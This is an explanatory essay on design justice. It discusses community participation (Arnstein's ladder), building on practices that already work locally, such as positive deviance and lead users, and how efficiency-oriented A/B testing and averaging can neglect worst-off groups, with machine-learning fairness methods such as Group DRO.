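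Costanza-Chock considers hiring more diverse designers necessary but insufficient. Research suggests that even diverse teams tend to picture a user from the dominant group unless someone specifies otherwise. Hiring can bring in some of the missing knowledge, but the new designers report to the same managers, and even a team that perfectly matched its users would work for a company with good reasons to favour the most profitable of them. Professional designers and their employers also usually keep most of the credit, patents and profits, even when community members supplied the ideas.

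Costanza-Chock therefore wants the people most affected to lead the work and own the results. Half a century earlier, Arnstein had written that some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant Black leaders to silence them.

### The steps from being informed to owning the result

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation at the US housing department, ranked kinds of participation by how much power residents had to determine the outcome. She arranged them as a ladder with eight rungs and illustrated it with cases from American social programmes.

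| Rung | What residents can do | Arnstein's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to officials' plans | A neighbourhood council endorses a centre that only refers people to the old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to correct their behaviour | A father whose baby died after a doctor sent it home gets an invitation to childcare classes |
| 3. Informing | Listen to officials | An official in Providence gives a technical explanation for putting four of six playgrounds in the white part of a mixed neighbourhood |
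| 4. Consultation | Give opinions that officials can ignore | Officials in New Haven ask 300 residents to raise their hands if they want a health clinic |
| 5. Placation | Advise, or hold a few seats | Officials put hand-picked poor residents on a board where others can outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate under rules that neither side can change alone | Philadelphia residents hold five of eleven seats and can block plans from going to the city council |
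| 7. Delegated power | Hold a majority or a veto | New Haven residents hold 11 of 21 seats and control $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant |
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | An elected board of poor Black farmers runs a cooperative with 1,150 members in Alabama |

Denver's planners learned about the shopkeepers through consultation, the fourth rung. The argument from knowledge may therefore require nothing higher, if officials are willing to change their minds. When they aren't, the argument about accountability applies, and it supports partnership or a higher rung, where residents can delay a decision.

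Philadelphia's residents had to fight for their partnership. The city wrote an application of more than 400 pages and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened to protest and got a couple of weeks to review the text. They returned with a new section that gave residents a share of power, and the city included it word for word. The residents' organisation also got more than $20,000 a month, enough to employ its own planners and organisers. Arnstein counted about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities in which residents had gained significant power. In all but one, they gained it through angry demands rather than the city's initiative.

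Residents can run a programme without owning anything. Arnstein's examples of citizen control include a factory in the Albina district of Portland, Oregon, that was to belong to its employees through a trust. Of these, the factory comes closest to what Costanza-Chock means by ownership, because employees who own a factory share in its profits and keep their claim to it after a grant runs out.

Arnstein warned that her ladder of participation might need 150 rungs to describe the real world, and that neither residents nor officials are a united group. She also took seriously the objections that community control costs more, is less efficient, and can leave residents in charge of a programme with too little money to succeed.

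A single project can also move up and down the ladder. Costanza-Chock suggests plotting the community's position at each phase of a design. An insurer might consult claimants at the start, ignore them while it builds the app, and invite them back to test the interface. Costanza-Chock writes that very few projects keep the community in control throughout.

### What practitioners proposed

For *#MoreThanCode*, researchers interviewed 109 people who use technology for social or public purposes, and held eleven focus groups with another 79. Most worked in the United States, in settings from government offices to protest movements. The project was itself participatory action research. According to its *A. Methodology* section, partner organisations joined after a first round of interviews and then developed the questions, analysis and recommendations together. Costanza-Chock was the lead author,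 so the study isn't independent support for the book.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that 52% of participants mentioned that projects must involve people from the communities they are meant to serve. In the same report, they write that "nearly all" interviewees held the stronger view that those people must be involved at every stage, but they don't reconcile the two statements. Participants also rated community-led design as the most successful model.

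Their stories of failure make that plausible. One funder had paid for a tool to help people claim a tax credit. Many people used the English version, but almost nobody used the Spanish or Vietnamese ones, and the funder didn't know why. Another participant had worked on a text-message system to help rural people register to vote. The developers added a way to vote by text without considering that someone might make phone companies hand over the messages, which would reveal how people had voted.

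However, these are practitioners' recollections and judgements. The researchers did not measure whether projects with community leadership did better than those without it, and participants had no agreed way of judging success.

The recommendations are more specific than anything in the principles. Community design boards, like those that review some research projects, would consider what harm a technology might do and whether anyone needs it. Developers and community groups would sign working agreements. Costanza-Chock's book suggests that these should cover roles, decisions and ownership of the product. Funders would require a plan for community accountability with each grant application, and cities could demand one from companies bidding for contracts. Universities would set up technology clinics modelled on legal clinics, where students work with clients dealing with unequal systems.

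A design board that can only advise would rank no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder. A signed agreement could amount to partnership if it lets the community withhold approval. The funders' requirement is harder for developers to ignore because their funding depends on it, but the developers then answer to the funder, who may be satisfied with a well-written plan. The requirement would do more for affected people if they could decide whether the developers had kept to the plan, and if the next payment depended on their decision.

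## The case for starting from what already works in a community

Affected people can lead a project and own the result but still end up with something they didn't need. To guard against this, designers following Principle 10 look for what people already do about a problem before proposing anything new.

The case for starting from what already works assumes that people have usually begun dealing with a problem before a designer arrives. It also assumes that whatever they have kept up for years has passed a test that no prototype has, because it works with the money, time and tools they have. If both are true, a designer who doesn't look for these efforts may spend a lot duplicating something useful, or may displace it.

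### Principle 10 as a procedure

Suppose a town council wants an app for booking lifts because elderly patients keep missing hospital appointments. Under principle 10, the designer would first find out who is already dealing with the problem, perhaps by asking the patients who do arrive how they got there. Suppose several of them name a retired bus driver who keeps a list of volunteer drivers. The designer would then learn what she does and why it works. Knowing which patients need help down the stairs may matter more than the cars. Next, the designer would ask whether she wants any help, which might be petrol money and somebody to cover her holidays. The designer would consider something new only if a gap remained, such as villages where she knows no drivers.

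Designers can easily skip the question of whether people want their help. In its 2017 zine, the Design Justice Network suggests that designers ask themselves "Does this community want me to work on this project?" and consider whether they are the right person for it. The graphic designer on the Toronto sports court went to a first meeting just to learn about the project and see if there was anything useful to do, and found that the team had no graphic designer.

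The idea is older than the network: five years before the Detroit workshop, the writer adrienne maree brown (2010) published the principles that the board and staff of Allied Media Projects had written together, in *we begin by listening*. The version on Allied Media Projects' website, *We begin by listening*, contains what looks like the source of principle 10: "Wherever there is a problem, there are already people acting on the problem". The organisation treats understanding what those people do as the starting point for any strategy, and holds that strategies which work with scarce resources tend to be the most sustainable. That is sometimes true, but people may also put up with a poor solution because they can't afford a better one.

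Principle 10 closely resembles asset-based community development, which John Kretzmann and John McKnight set out in *Building Communities from the Inside Out* (1993). Its practitioners start with what a neighbourhood has, rather than with a conventional survey of what it lacks. They try to connect assets such as residents' skills, clubs, churches and local institutions. In *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock wants designers to make the same shift from needs to assets.

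But a list of a neighbourhood's strengths can become an excuse for spending less there. Allied Media Projects tries to avoid this by mapping power as well as resources and looking for ways to shift that power. The network likewise holds that marginalised communities lack resources, not creativity. On that view, the bus driver's list justifies paying for her petrol but not cutting the hospital's own transport.

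### Knowing when not to design

Looking for what already works in a community is of little use if the only possible outcome is a new product. The Design Justice Network therefore tells designers that some problems have no design solution, or none that suits their particular skills. It recommends supporting community organising, social work or policy campaigns instead, and notes that a movement may need somebody to run meetings or look after children. The advice is sound but hard for people who earn their living by designing to follow, because nobody pays them to recommend other kinds of help, such as money for petrol.

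Costanza-Chock's main example of what happens without such restraint is the Reinvent the Toilet Challenge, which the Gates Foundation launched in 2011 to help the 2.5 billion people without safe, affordable sanitation. The toilet had to work without mains water, sewers or electricity and cost less than five US cents per user per day. By 2018 the foundation had put more than $200 million into the challenge and related research. Several of the winning designs heated faeces to very high temperatures, and one produced chlorine gas.

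Much simpler methods already existed. A household can cover its waste with ash or sawdust in a bucket, empty the bucket into a compost bin, and have usable soil within a year. According to *Design Justice*, the foundation neither mentioned such methods in the challenge nor funded work to improve them. Costanza-Chock also cites Urvashi Prasad, who argued in 2012 that many toilets in India's urban slums were badly maintained and that keeping them working mattered more than inventing a new one.

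The argument about maintenance is convincing, but the one about buckets is less so, because people have composted human waste for centuries, yet billions still had no safe toilet. Costanza-Chock grants that composting takes space, and Prasad describes slum homes of 12 square metres, where a compost bin would be as hard to fit as a new toilet. The foundation should have looked at existing methods first, but it might still have concluded that crowded cities needed something else.

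### Two projects from the network's exhibition

Jemez Pueblo, a Native American community in New Mexico, had a local practice of building with earth. The community's development corporation and housing department worked with architects from Pyatt Studio on houses that families could build themselves. They held separate meetings with elders, high-school students and the wider community. The elders recalled how everybody used to help build homes from local materials. The students wanted more bedrooms and somewhere to study. People at the wider meeting wanted to move away from the federal housing department's model and give work to native-owned companies.

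The resulting plan combined traditional adobe with machine-compressed earth blocks, and the development corporation set up block-making to provide local jobs. When the network published its 2016 exhibition zine, *Design Justice*, the team still had to monitor the houses for a year, and the only reported effect was that the project had "engaged and excited" local people. The elders remembered communal building, but the architects didn't find it still in use. Principle 10 covers it because the principle also honours traditional knowledge, but a remembered practice hasn't been shown to work under present conditions.

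Contratados is a website where Mexican migrant workers can review the recruiters and employers who offer them jobs in the United States. The Center for Migrant Rights, an advocacy group, started the project and hired the design collective Research Action Design. At workshops with past, present and prospective migrant workers, the designers studied how information about recruiters already circulated. They learned that many workers had very little internet access, so they added radio dramas and pocket-sized comics about workers' rights. The project cost about $100,000 over several years, and the Center for Migrant Rights owns and maintains it.

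By 2016, according to *Design Justice*, the site had received more than half a million visits and hundreds of reviews. That is a small number of reviews for 90,000 visa holders, and a worker with an offer from an unreviewed employer learns little from the site. The zine has no figures on whether fewer workers were cheated, and the account of the project's success comes from its own team, which included Lee and Costanza-Chock. Still, the search clearly changed the design, since a team that started with the website might never have made the radio dramas.

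### Did activists invent Twitter?

Costanza-Chock argues that social movements and ordinary users create many inventions that companies later take over. The best-known example in *Design Justice* is TXTMob, a tool for sending text messages to a group, which Tad Hirsch developed as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. At the 2004 protests against the Republican National Convention in New York, hundreds of people used it to share news of police movements and decide which street corners to block.

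Several activist programmers who later discussed TXTMob with Hirsch worked at Odeo, a podcasting company that was running out of money. When Odeo asked its employees for new ideas, one team presented TXTMob and explained what had worked at the protests and what hadn't. Within weeks Odeo had a prototype of Twitter. In the more familiar version, the idea came from Jack Dorsey, one of Twitter's founders.

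In the 2017 zine, Costanza-Chock wrote that anarchist activists "created the demo design for Twitter". Hirsch claims less, writing that "TXTmob wasn't Twitter" and crediting the company's team with the changes that let the service grow. He had shared the code freely and doesn't think anybody stole it. But he believes that something very like Twitter would have appeared without Dorsey, and might not have without earlier tinkerers.

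TXTMob seems to have influenced Twitter, though nobody can show that Twitter depended on it. The story offers mixed support for principle 10. Hirsch was a trained designer at a leading university, so TXTMob was hardly a practice that a community had worked out before any designer arrived. It also relied on a free route into the phone networks that operators would have blocked if many more people had used it.

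Mobile money in Kenya is a better example. Phone users there paid each other by buying prepaid cards and texting the card numbers. Phone companies noticed and launched payment services such as M-Pesa. The users had shown that people wanted to send money by phone and had found a way to do it, and the companies could offer it to everybody.

### Lead users at 3M

Companies have tested a commercial version of the same idea. The people von Hippel calls lead users have needs that the rest of the market will have later, and they stand to gain a lot from a solution, so they have often built one. At the manufacturer 3M, some teams sought out lead users and developed their ideas, while others in the same divisions used conventional methods.

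*Performance Assessment of the Lead User Idea-Generation Process for New Product Development* (Lilien, Morrison and colleagues, 2002) compared five funded ideas from lead-user teams with 42 from conventional teams. The lead-user projects had average forecast sales of $146 million a year after five years, more than eight times the average for the conventional projects.

These were forecasts, not sales, and five is a very small sample. Teams were not assigned to a method at random, so the lead-user method may have attracted better teams. Von Hippel, who developed the method, was also one of the researchers.

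Even if the advantage is real, it supports only part of principle 10. 3M's teams also looked for users in other industries who faced a similar problem in a more extreme form, which is closer to the 2015 draft's borrowing from "other contexts" than to the 2018 wording. A firm profits from lead users because many customers will eventually want the same thing. Costanza-Chock extends the theory to marginalised people, who can test solutions cheaply in daily life. But some of their needs, such as those of people with a rare disability, may remain unusual, and a company then has little reason to build on what they have made.

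### Positive deviance in Vietnam

Positive deviance, a public health method, follows principle 10 almost step by step. It is based on the observation that a few people in a poor community often do better than neighbours with the same resources because they do something unusual. *A Next Generation Assets-Based Public Health Intervention Development Model* groups the method with lead-user research, since both look for solutions that people have already worked out for themselves.

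*The power of positive deviance* (Marsh, Schroeder and colleagues, 2004) describes how the approach works. Health workers and residents agree on what counts as a good outcome and find four to six people who have achieved it against the odds. They interview and observe these people, check that others could copy what they do, and organise activities in which neighbours can practise it.

Save the Children sent Jerry Sternin to Vietnam in 1990 to start a nutrition programme. According to Singhal (2014), two-thirds of Vietnamese children under five were malnourished. Some poor families still had thriving children, and their mothers were adding tiny shrimps and crabs to the cooking pot. Other mothers learned to do the same.

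Severe malnutrition fell by 74% among the children under three who took part in the programme in Vietnam in the early 1990s. Marsh and colleagues concede that the early evaluations were too weakly designed to show that the programme caused the improvement. Families might have been eating better anyway as Vietnam grew richer.

Mackintosh and Marsh (2002), in *Sustained positive deviant child care practices and their effects on child growth*, later studied whether the new habits lasted. They compared 46 households from the programme with 25 in a neighbouring community, three and four years after the programme ended, and focused on younger siblings who had never taken part. These children averaged 1.82 standard deviations below the international reference weight for their age, against 2.45 in the comparison group. Their mothers also fed them more often, at 2.9 main meals a day against 2.2. The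 difference in height was not statistically significant. With only one comparison community, some other local difference could explain the results, but they suggest that mothers kept up the habits without further help.

Save the Children then commissioned a stronger test. In *Design of a prospective, randomized evaluation of an integrated nutrition program*, Marsh and Pachon (2002) describe choosing 12 poor communes with documented child malnutrition. Six received the programme and six served as controls. Researchers followed 238 children, aged 5 to 25 months at the start, from December 1999 to December 2000.

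*An integrated child nutrition intervention improved growth of younger, more malnourished children* (2002) reports that children in the programme did not, overall, grow significantly better than those in the control communes. Programme children who were malnourished and no older than 15 months at the start did benefit. In the first four months, their weight-for-age score dropped by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for similar children in the control communes. The researchers suggest that the overall result may reflect a lower rate of malnutrition than they had expected, or the deworming treatment given to children in the control communes.

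Marsh and colleagues, including Jerry and Monique Sternin, who had designed such programmes, give a more favourable summary of the trial. They write that the children in the programme "grew better" but do not mention the overall result. They also report other benefits, including larger meals and fewer respiratory infections. It seems that the programme changed how families fed their children and helped the youngest and worst-nourished to grow, but did not measurably help the average child that year.

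Later evidence is somewhat more favourable. *Evaluation of mobile phone‐based Positive Deviance/Hearth child undernutrition program in Cambodia* describes a trial that randomly assigned 24 health-centre areas to three groups. All three received the country's basic nutrition package, and the control group received only that. According to the review *Effectiveness of Positive Deviance Approach to Reduce Malnutrition among under Five Children*, the rate of underweight fell by 12.8% in the positive deviance group compared with the control group.

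None of these studies isolates the effect of drawing on what already works locally, which is the part that matters most to principle 10. They compare a whole programme with no programme or a reduced version. A direct test would give one group advice drawn from successful local families, give another group standard advice, and put equal effort into both.

The local search may not produce different advice. *Designing a Community-Based Nutrition Program Using the Hearth Model*, a field guide, summarises research showing that thriving infants breastfeed, and that thriving older children eat more varied food and live in cleaner homes. It calls these findings "numbingly obvious". If so, the benefit may come more from persuading people than from discovering new advice. Villagers told health workers that learning someone in their own community had already solved the problem motivated them. A mother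 may well trust a neighbour on the same income more than a leaflet that gives the same advice.

### When local practice is unjust or not enough

The bus driver's list might work for some people but not others if she recruited only from her own church and never offered a lift to a newcomer. Costanza-Chock accepts in *Design Justice* that community design spaces are not "utopias". For example, a car repair shop may be a place where working-class men share technical skill but women are kept out.

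Positive deviance offers a partial answer because it involves looking for exceptions to local custom. In Egypt, health workers found that poor parents with well-nourished children fed them eggs, beans and green vegetables, contrary to custom. Campaigners there also used the method against female genital cutting. The practices that already work in a community may therefore be those of people who break with its customs.

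Starting from what already works still requires someone to decide what counts as working. *Research in action*, which applies positive deviance to hospitals, limits the method to cases where there are widely accepted measures of performance. Almost everyone agrees that children should not be malnourished, but there is less agreement about what makes a good toilet. A Loughborough University team funded by the Gates Foundation found that many people in Ahmedabad wanted a toilet they could sit on, although squatting has health benefits. Costanza-Chock wonders whether to campaign for squat toilets or respect what people want, and calls this a "perhaps unresolvable tension". Under the other principles, designers can ask the people whom a practice serves worst and judge the practice by its results, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

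Local practice may also not be enough. Marsh and colleagues write that positive deviance is no use where the necessary food or service isn't available. *Improving Peer Relationships Through Positive Deviance Practices* restricts the approach to problems that require a change in behaviour and are not purely technical. For example, if a village's only well contains arsenic, observing the healthiest family won't make the water safe.

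The approach is also hard to expand. Each community is supposed to discover its own solutions, which takes trained staff every time, and a practice that suits one place may not suit the next. Supporters can reply that principle 10 only asks designers to look locally first, and that they can still bring in an engineer or outside money when they find a gap. Costanza-Chock explicitly allows for using outside resources to improve local solutions, spread them or make them cheaper. That answer is good enough for most projects, but people in an emergency may not have time for the local search.

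### Credit, payment and ownership

People who look for good ideas in a community can also take them. Costanza-Chock writes in *Design Justice* that firms have mostly used von Hippel's research to appropriate users' inventions for profit. Costanza-Chock proposes shared ownership, as well as naming community partners in agreements, patents and licences. One model is Anil Gupta's Honey Bee Network, which recognises local inventors by name. But recognition doesn't provide inventors with an income. For example, the Kenyans who first sent card numbers by text now appear in academic work on innovation, while phone companies sell the service.

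Some people would rather have no recognition. Costanza-Chock notes that marginalised communities sometimes hide what they do, to keep companies from copying it or to avoid the police. The bus driver may have no licence or insurance for what amounts to a taxi service, and a council report praising her could get it shut down. A designer should therefore get permission before studying a practice in detail, not only before offering to help, although Principle 10 does not mention permission.

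Local ownership also came up at an October 2026 summit on PeaceTech, or technology for peace work. PeaceTech Alliance's *Can We Design PeaceTech Without Do No Harm and Community Development?* (2026) describes a panel on who should define the problem the technology is meant to solve. Lena Slachmuijlder of Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organisation, pointed out that AI tools can help people prepare for difficult conversations without giving them any influence over how companies develop or govern the tools. People may gain confidence and become dependent at the same time. The panel discussed a design approach centred on peacebuilders, but only as a possible direction for future work.

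The same thing could happen with the council's app. Patients might find it more convenient than ringing the bus driver, and her volunteers would gradually leave. If the council then stopped paying for the app, patients would have neither the app nor the volunteers.

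## The case for designing for efficiency, and where design justice departs from it

The council may still have good reasons to want the app. It can book a thousand lifts as easily as ten, it works when the bus driver is on holiday, and each extra booking costs almost nothing once the app exists. Designers who prioritise efficiency put such advantages first, choosing the option with the best average result on a measure such as time, cost, errors or revenue.

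### What counts as usable

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the standard definition of usability as the extent to which "specified users" can achieve "specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a specified context. Effectiveness means how accurately and completely people achieve their goals. Efficiency compares the results with the time, effort, money and materials used. Satisfaction depends on how well the experience meets people's needs and expectations. For the car insurer's claims app, a designer might count how many claimants complete the form correctly, time them, and ask how satisfied they were.

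Usability in this sense is an outcome of use, not a property of the product. The same app may be usable for a driver at a desk and unusable for one at the roadside with a broken wrist. The definition does not require designers to average the two drivers. ISO also has a term for groups of users whose characteristics affect usability. Its definition of harm covers people other than the user, so the cyclist whom a policyholder knocked over counts as a stakeholder.

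However, the definition leaves open who specifies the users and the goals. An insurer that specifies "policyholders with a recent smartphone" as its users could get an excellent result even if many claimants can't use the app.

### The case for efficiency

Standard products are cheap because many buyers share the cost of designing them. If an insurer spends $1 million on one app for a million policyholders, the app costs each a dollar. Building ten versions for ten groups might raise that to ten dollars each, and a higher premium hurts poor drivers most. Small savings of time also add up. A minute saved on each of a million claims comes to more than 16,000 hours. In Kenya, offering mobile money to everybody required large companies with a standard service.

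The other argument for efficiency-oriented design is that designers' judgement is unreliable, so their ideas need testing. In an A/B test, a website shows each visitor one of two versions at random, so the company can attribute a clear difference in results to the change itself. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues reported in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009) that only about a third of the ideas tested at the company improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made things worse.

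Experts were also bad at predicting which ideas would work. Microsoft tested six designs for a box that helped people search for a home, and only three of 21 people guessed the winner. The winning design raised referral revenue by almost 10%. Kohavi and colleagues later offered a polo shirt to anyone who could predict the results of six of eight experiments. More than 200 people tried and nobody won. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, fewer than the roughly 2.7 expected from guessing randomly among the three possible answers.

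The failure rate may be somewhat misleading, because teams are more likely to test ideas they have doubts about. But Amazon commonly tested every new feature, and fewer than half succeeded there too. The travel site Booking.com has reported that nine in ten of its ideas fail, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. O'Reilly adds that such figures probably cover only ideas that are easy to test, such as changes to a page's layout. Closing a call centre, for example, is much harder to test.

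Experiments can also protect users from the company whose product they use. Microsoft's marketing team wanted to add three more advertisements to the MSN home page and expected them to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. In a 12-day test on 5% of US visitors, clicks on the page fell by 0.35%. Kohavi and colleagues estimated that the lost clicks were worth more than the expected revenue, and Microsoft dropped the plan.

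People who believe in design justice should take this evidence seriously, because Principle 3 puts impact above intentions and a randomised experiment is one of the best ways to measure impact. The evidence is also a reason to test ideas that seem good, including those from community meetings. Claimants know things about their lives that the insurer doesn't, but they may be no better than Microsoft's staff at guessing which of two forms they will finish sooner.

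### Better for whom?

In *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock grants that A/B testing has greatly improved ordinary websites, but objects that companies treat the winning version as better without asking "Better for whom?" Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people use a form, and a company compares two versions by how many seconds people take to complete them.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
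| 900 users | 10 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 100 users | 20 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Average of all 1,000 | 11 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Slower group | 20 seconds | 12 seconds |

Version A is a second faster on average, though it takes each person in the smaller group eight seconds longer. A defender of efficiency can accept this openly, because choosing B would save the smaller group 800 seconds in total but add 1,800 for the larger group. By that reasoning, A is the better choice until the smaller group makes up a fifth of all users. The dispute is about whether small gains for many people can justify a larger loss for a few.

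The company may not know it has made this choice. *Interpretable Assessment of Fairness During Model Evaluation* (2020) points out that A/B tests usually report the average effect, which implicitly assumes that a change affects everyone similarly. A manager who sees only "A is one second faster" has no reason to look for the hundred people.

If half of the smaller group gives up and leaves, the average in the next test is about 10.5 seconds for A and still 12 for B, so A's lead grows from one second to about one and a half. Nobody has become any faster. A's average has improved by about half a second because the company has lost some of the people it served worst.

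Costanza-Chock describes such effects as "self-reinforcing spirals" and gives the example of language. If a US website opens in English, some people who speak only Spanish will leave. A later test of English against Spanish menus will favour English, because most of the people who would have preferred Spanish have gone. About 41 million people in the United States speak Spanish at home.

Averages can hide real differences. In *Fairness through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) analysed thousands of experiments at LinkedIn, the professional networking site, and found that changes with no average effect often did affect some people. One attempt to promote a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Saint-Jacques and colleagues attribute such surprises partly to designers who picture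 an average user "that does not actually exist".

Sometimes the same change improves both efficiency and equality. Making the site faster and more reliable often helped the least active members most, probably because some of them had slow phones or connections. A version of the app for slow networks raised average engagement and made engagement more equal among members.

### The average and the worst-off group

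The choice between A and B can be stated generally. Let p_g be the share of users in group g, and R_g that group's average loss, measured in seconds, errors or money, for example. Efficiency-oriented design minimises the average loss across all users, which is the sum of p_g × R_g over all groups. The alternative is to minimise the largest R_g. Smaller groups' losses count for less under the first rule, while group size makes no difference under the second.

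Machine-learning researchers call the second rule group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to medical data in which patients have had different combinations of tests. Group DRO trains the model to do as well as possible on the mix of patients for which it performs worst. That mix consists entirely of patients from the group that the model serves worst, so the model has to improve on that group.

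Taken literally, the worst-group rule can give absurd results. A version C that took everybody 19 seconds would beat A, because its slowest group would take 19 seconds instead of 20. But 900 people would each lose nine seconds so that 100 could each gain one. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) warns that methods for narrowing a gap can do so by making the better-off group worse off. One alternative it describes is to set a floor for each group. For example, a company could choose the fastest version in which no group takes longer than 15 seconds on average, which here would be B, the only version that qualifies.

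The rule also causes problems in practice. According to *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), Group DRO has substantially reduced errors for the worst-served groups on standard tests, but the model can memorise the few examples it has of a small group. The study's lung scans included only five training examples from women with one type of cancer. Training can also focus on a single difficult group and neglect the others.

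LinkedIn used a measure that allows positions between the two rules, the Atkinson index, which economists developed to compare incomes. Its parameter ε represents how much the person deciding dislikes inequality. For visits x, the index is 1 − M/m, where m is the ordinary average and M is the average of x^(1−ε), raised to the power 1/(1−ε). Suppose five people visit a site 3.5 times a day and five visit 0.5 times. The average is two visits, and with ε at 0.5 the index is about 0.17. A manager with that preference would give up to about 17% of all visits to have the rest shared equally. When ε is zero, only the total matters, and as ε rises, the result depends more and more on whoever has least.

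Saint-Jacques and colleagues propose finding a manager's ε by asking a question. Suppose the busier half of a site's members account for 95% of its million weekly visits, and engineers can lower that share to 70%, but total visits will fall. What is the lowest total the manager would accept? To answer, a manager who claims to care about inequality has to say how many visits they would give up to reduce it.

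### When the people served badly leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models the spiral mathematically. In the model, a company trains a system on its current users, some of them leave, and the company retrains it on those who remain plus any newcomers. Each group's next size is its current size times the share who stay, plus its newcomers, and fewer people stay when the system serves them badly.

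Even a system that starts out fair can become unfair in this model. Suppose half the users want the answer −1, half want +1, and each person's loss is the distance from the answer they want. With equal numbers, 0 has the same average loss as any other answer between the two, and it treats both sides alike. But if chance leaves 501 people on one side and 499 on the other, the answer with the lowest average loss becomes the one the larger side wants. Those 501 people have no loss, while the other 499 have a loss of two, so more of the smaller group leave and the imbalance grows.

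Companies often don't record race or dialect, so the researchers' remedy is a form of worst-case training that doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. It gives no weight to losses below a threshold and extra weight to large losses above it. This sets an upper limit on the average loss of every group above a chosen minimum size.

They tried the method on software that suggests the next word as people type. They trained the software on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and paid 1,000 people to retype tweets with its help. Among people given the African-American English tweets, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the software from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly among people given the Standard American English tweets.

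These results come from a simulation based on survey answers, so Hashimoto and colleagues did not observe anybody leaving. They also assigned people to a dialect whether or not they spoke it. They warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or university admissions, because the groups it protects may not be those with a history of discrimination.

Later research suggests that competition may not solve the problem, even though a neglected group can go to a rival. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) modelled a market in which people sometimes choose a platform out of habit and sometimes because it serves them best. They proved that when habit decides at least half the time, a platform can fit its own users perfectly while doing arbitrarily badly on the population as a whole, even when there is a model that would serve everyone well.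 This may suit people who have a platform built around them, but presumably not a small group scattered across several. Letting a platform learn from its rivals' predictions can help if enough of those rivals, or a known market leader, serve the whole population well.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) summarises a central finding of this research, that imposing fairness in each round may fail to produce it over the whole period and may even harm the disadvantaged group. In a loan simulation, *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) compared a rule that equalised the lender's decisions with one that equalised outcomes. Under the first rule, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. Nearly everyone received a loan under the second rule and the wealth gap closed, but the lender kept only two-thirds of its maximum profit.

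The spiral also depends on people being able to leave. Benefit claimants usually can't, so their share of the average doesn't shrink, and they go on losing their eight seconds.

Even when nobody leaves, some users can lose out in less visible ways. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes a model of a recommendation system in which users in the majority get the item they like best, while those in the minority get one that is merely popular.

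### Testing by group, and who chose the measure

A company can partly answer the complaint by reporting each group's results alongside the average. In *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock suggests comparing, for example, the responses of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If all four groups prefer the same version, the company can go ahead with more confidence. If they don't, it has to decide openly whose preference to follow.

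Combinations of characteristics matter here for the reasons Crenshaw gave, and they also matter for physical products. Costanza-Chock imagines an automatic soap dispenser that has to work more than 95% of the time before it goes on sale. A dispenser could pass by working 99% of the time for 92% of people and only half the time for the other 8%, who might be those with the darkest skin. Setting a separate requirement for each group would reveal the fault before the product was sold.

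But groups soon become small when characteristics are combined. Four yes-or-no characteristics produce 16 groups, so a test with 1,000 people would have about 31 in each group for each version, too few to detect most differences. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments*, developed a method that guarantees a standard of fairness for each group with as few participants as possible, and calculated how many more people the guarantee requires. Companies may also lack the information to sort people into groups. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023) deals with experiments in which a treatment may harm one group but nobody knows who belongs to it.

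Inequality measures avoid some of this difficulty because they don't need a list of groups. LinkedIn's analysts repeatedly found that members with weak professional networks fared differently from well-connected ones, a difference they would have missed by checking only race and sex.

The company may still be measuring the wrong thing. Microsoft once tested showing an advertisement after the first video instead of before it. People came back just over 2% more often, but the number of advertisements shown fell by more than half, so the change didn't pay. Kohavi and colleagues also found that viewers were "not sensitive" to the time between advertisements, and Microsoft cut the minimum gap from 180 seconds to 90. The experiment reliably showed what would make more money, but people who keep watching may still dislike the interruptions.

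Costanza-Chock makes a similar point with an imaginary university application form that has "White" already selected under race. Since most applicants are white, this saves clicks on average. Everyone else has to make an extra click and is unpleasantly reminded that the form was designed with white applicants in mind. Testing by group would reveal the extra click, but it would miss the insult because nobody set out to measure it. Similarly, LinkedIn counted it as a success when notifications brought its least active members back to the site, though some of them may have preferred to stay away.

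Defenders of A/B testing can rightly reply that it works with any measure, so a bad measure is no argument against experiments. But an insurer could test its claims app by group, publish every result, and still measure only how fast people complete the form, when claimants might care more about how soon they get their money. Design justice departs from efficiency-oriented design because, under principles 2 and 8, claimants should help choose the measure and have some control over what happens next.

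The two approaches can then work together. A panel of claimants might decide that the most important measure is how long the tenth of claimants who are paid last have to wait. The insurer could then use an A/B test to find out which version of the form shortens that wait, so neither side would have to guess what claimants value or which form works better. Whether a company with a billion users could share the choice in this way is a separate problem.

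### Value-sensitive, universal and inclusive design

Several older approaches also reject design for an average user, but most leave professional designers in charge. Value-sensitive design began in the 1990s with Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who studied 17 computer systems and found several sources of bias. Designers can build society's existing prejudices into a system, a technical component can work badly for some people, or a system can become biased when new kinds of people start to use it. Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted "freedom from bias" to count towards a system's quality, as accuracy and efficiency do.

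Value-sensitive design and design justice both hold that technology is never neutral and that most bias is unintended. Value-sensitive design also encourages designers to check whether a system serves the values they intended. For example, a medical records system might let patients restrict who sees their data. If the defaults expose everything and most patients never change them, the system fails to protect privacy.

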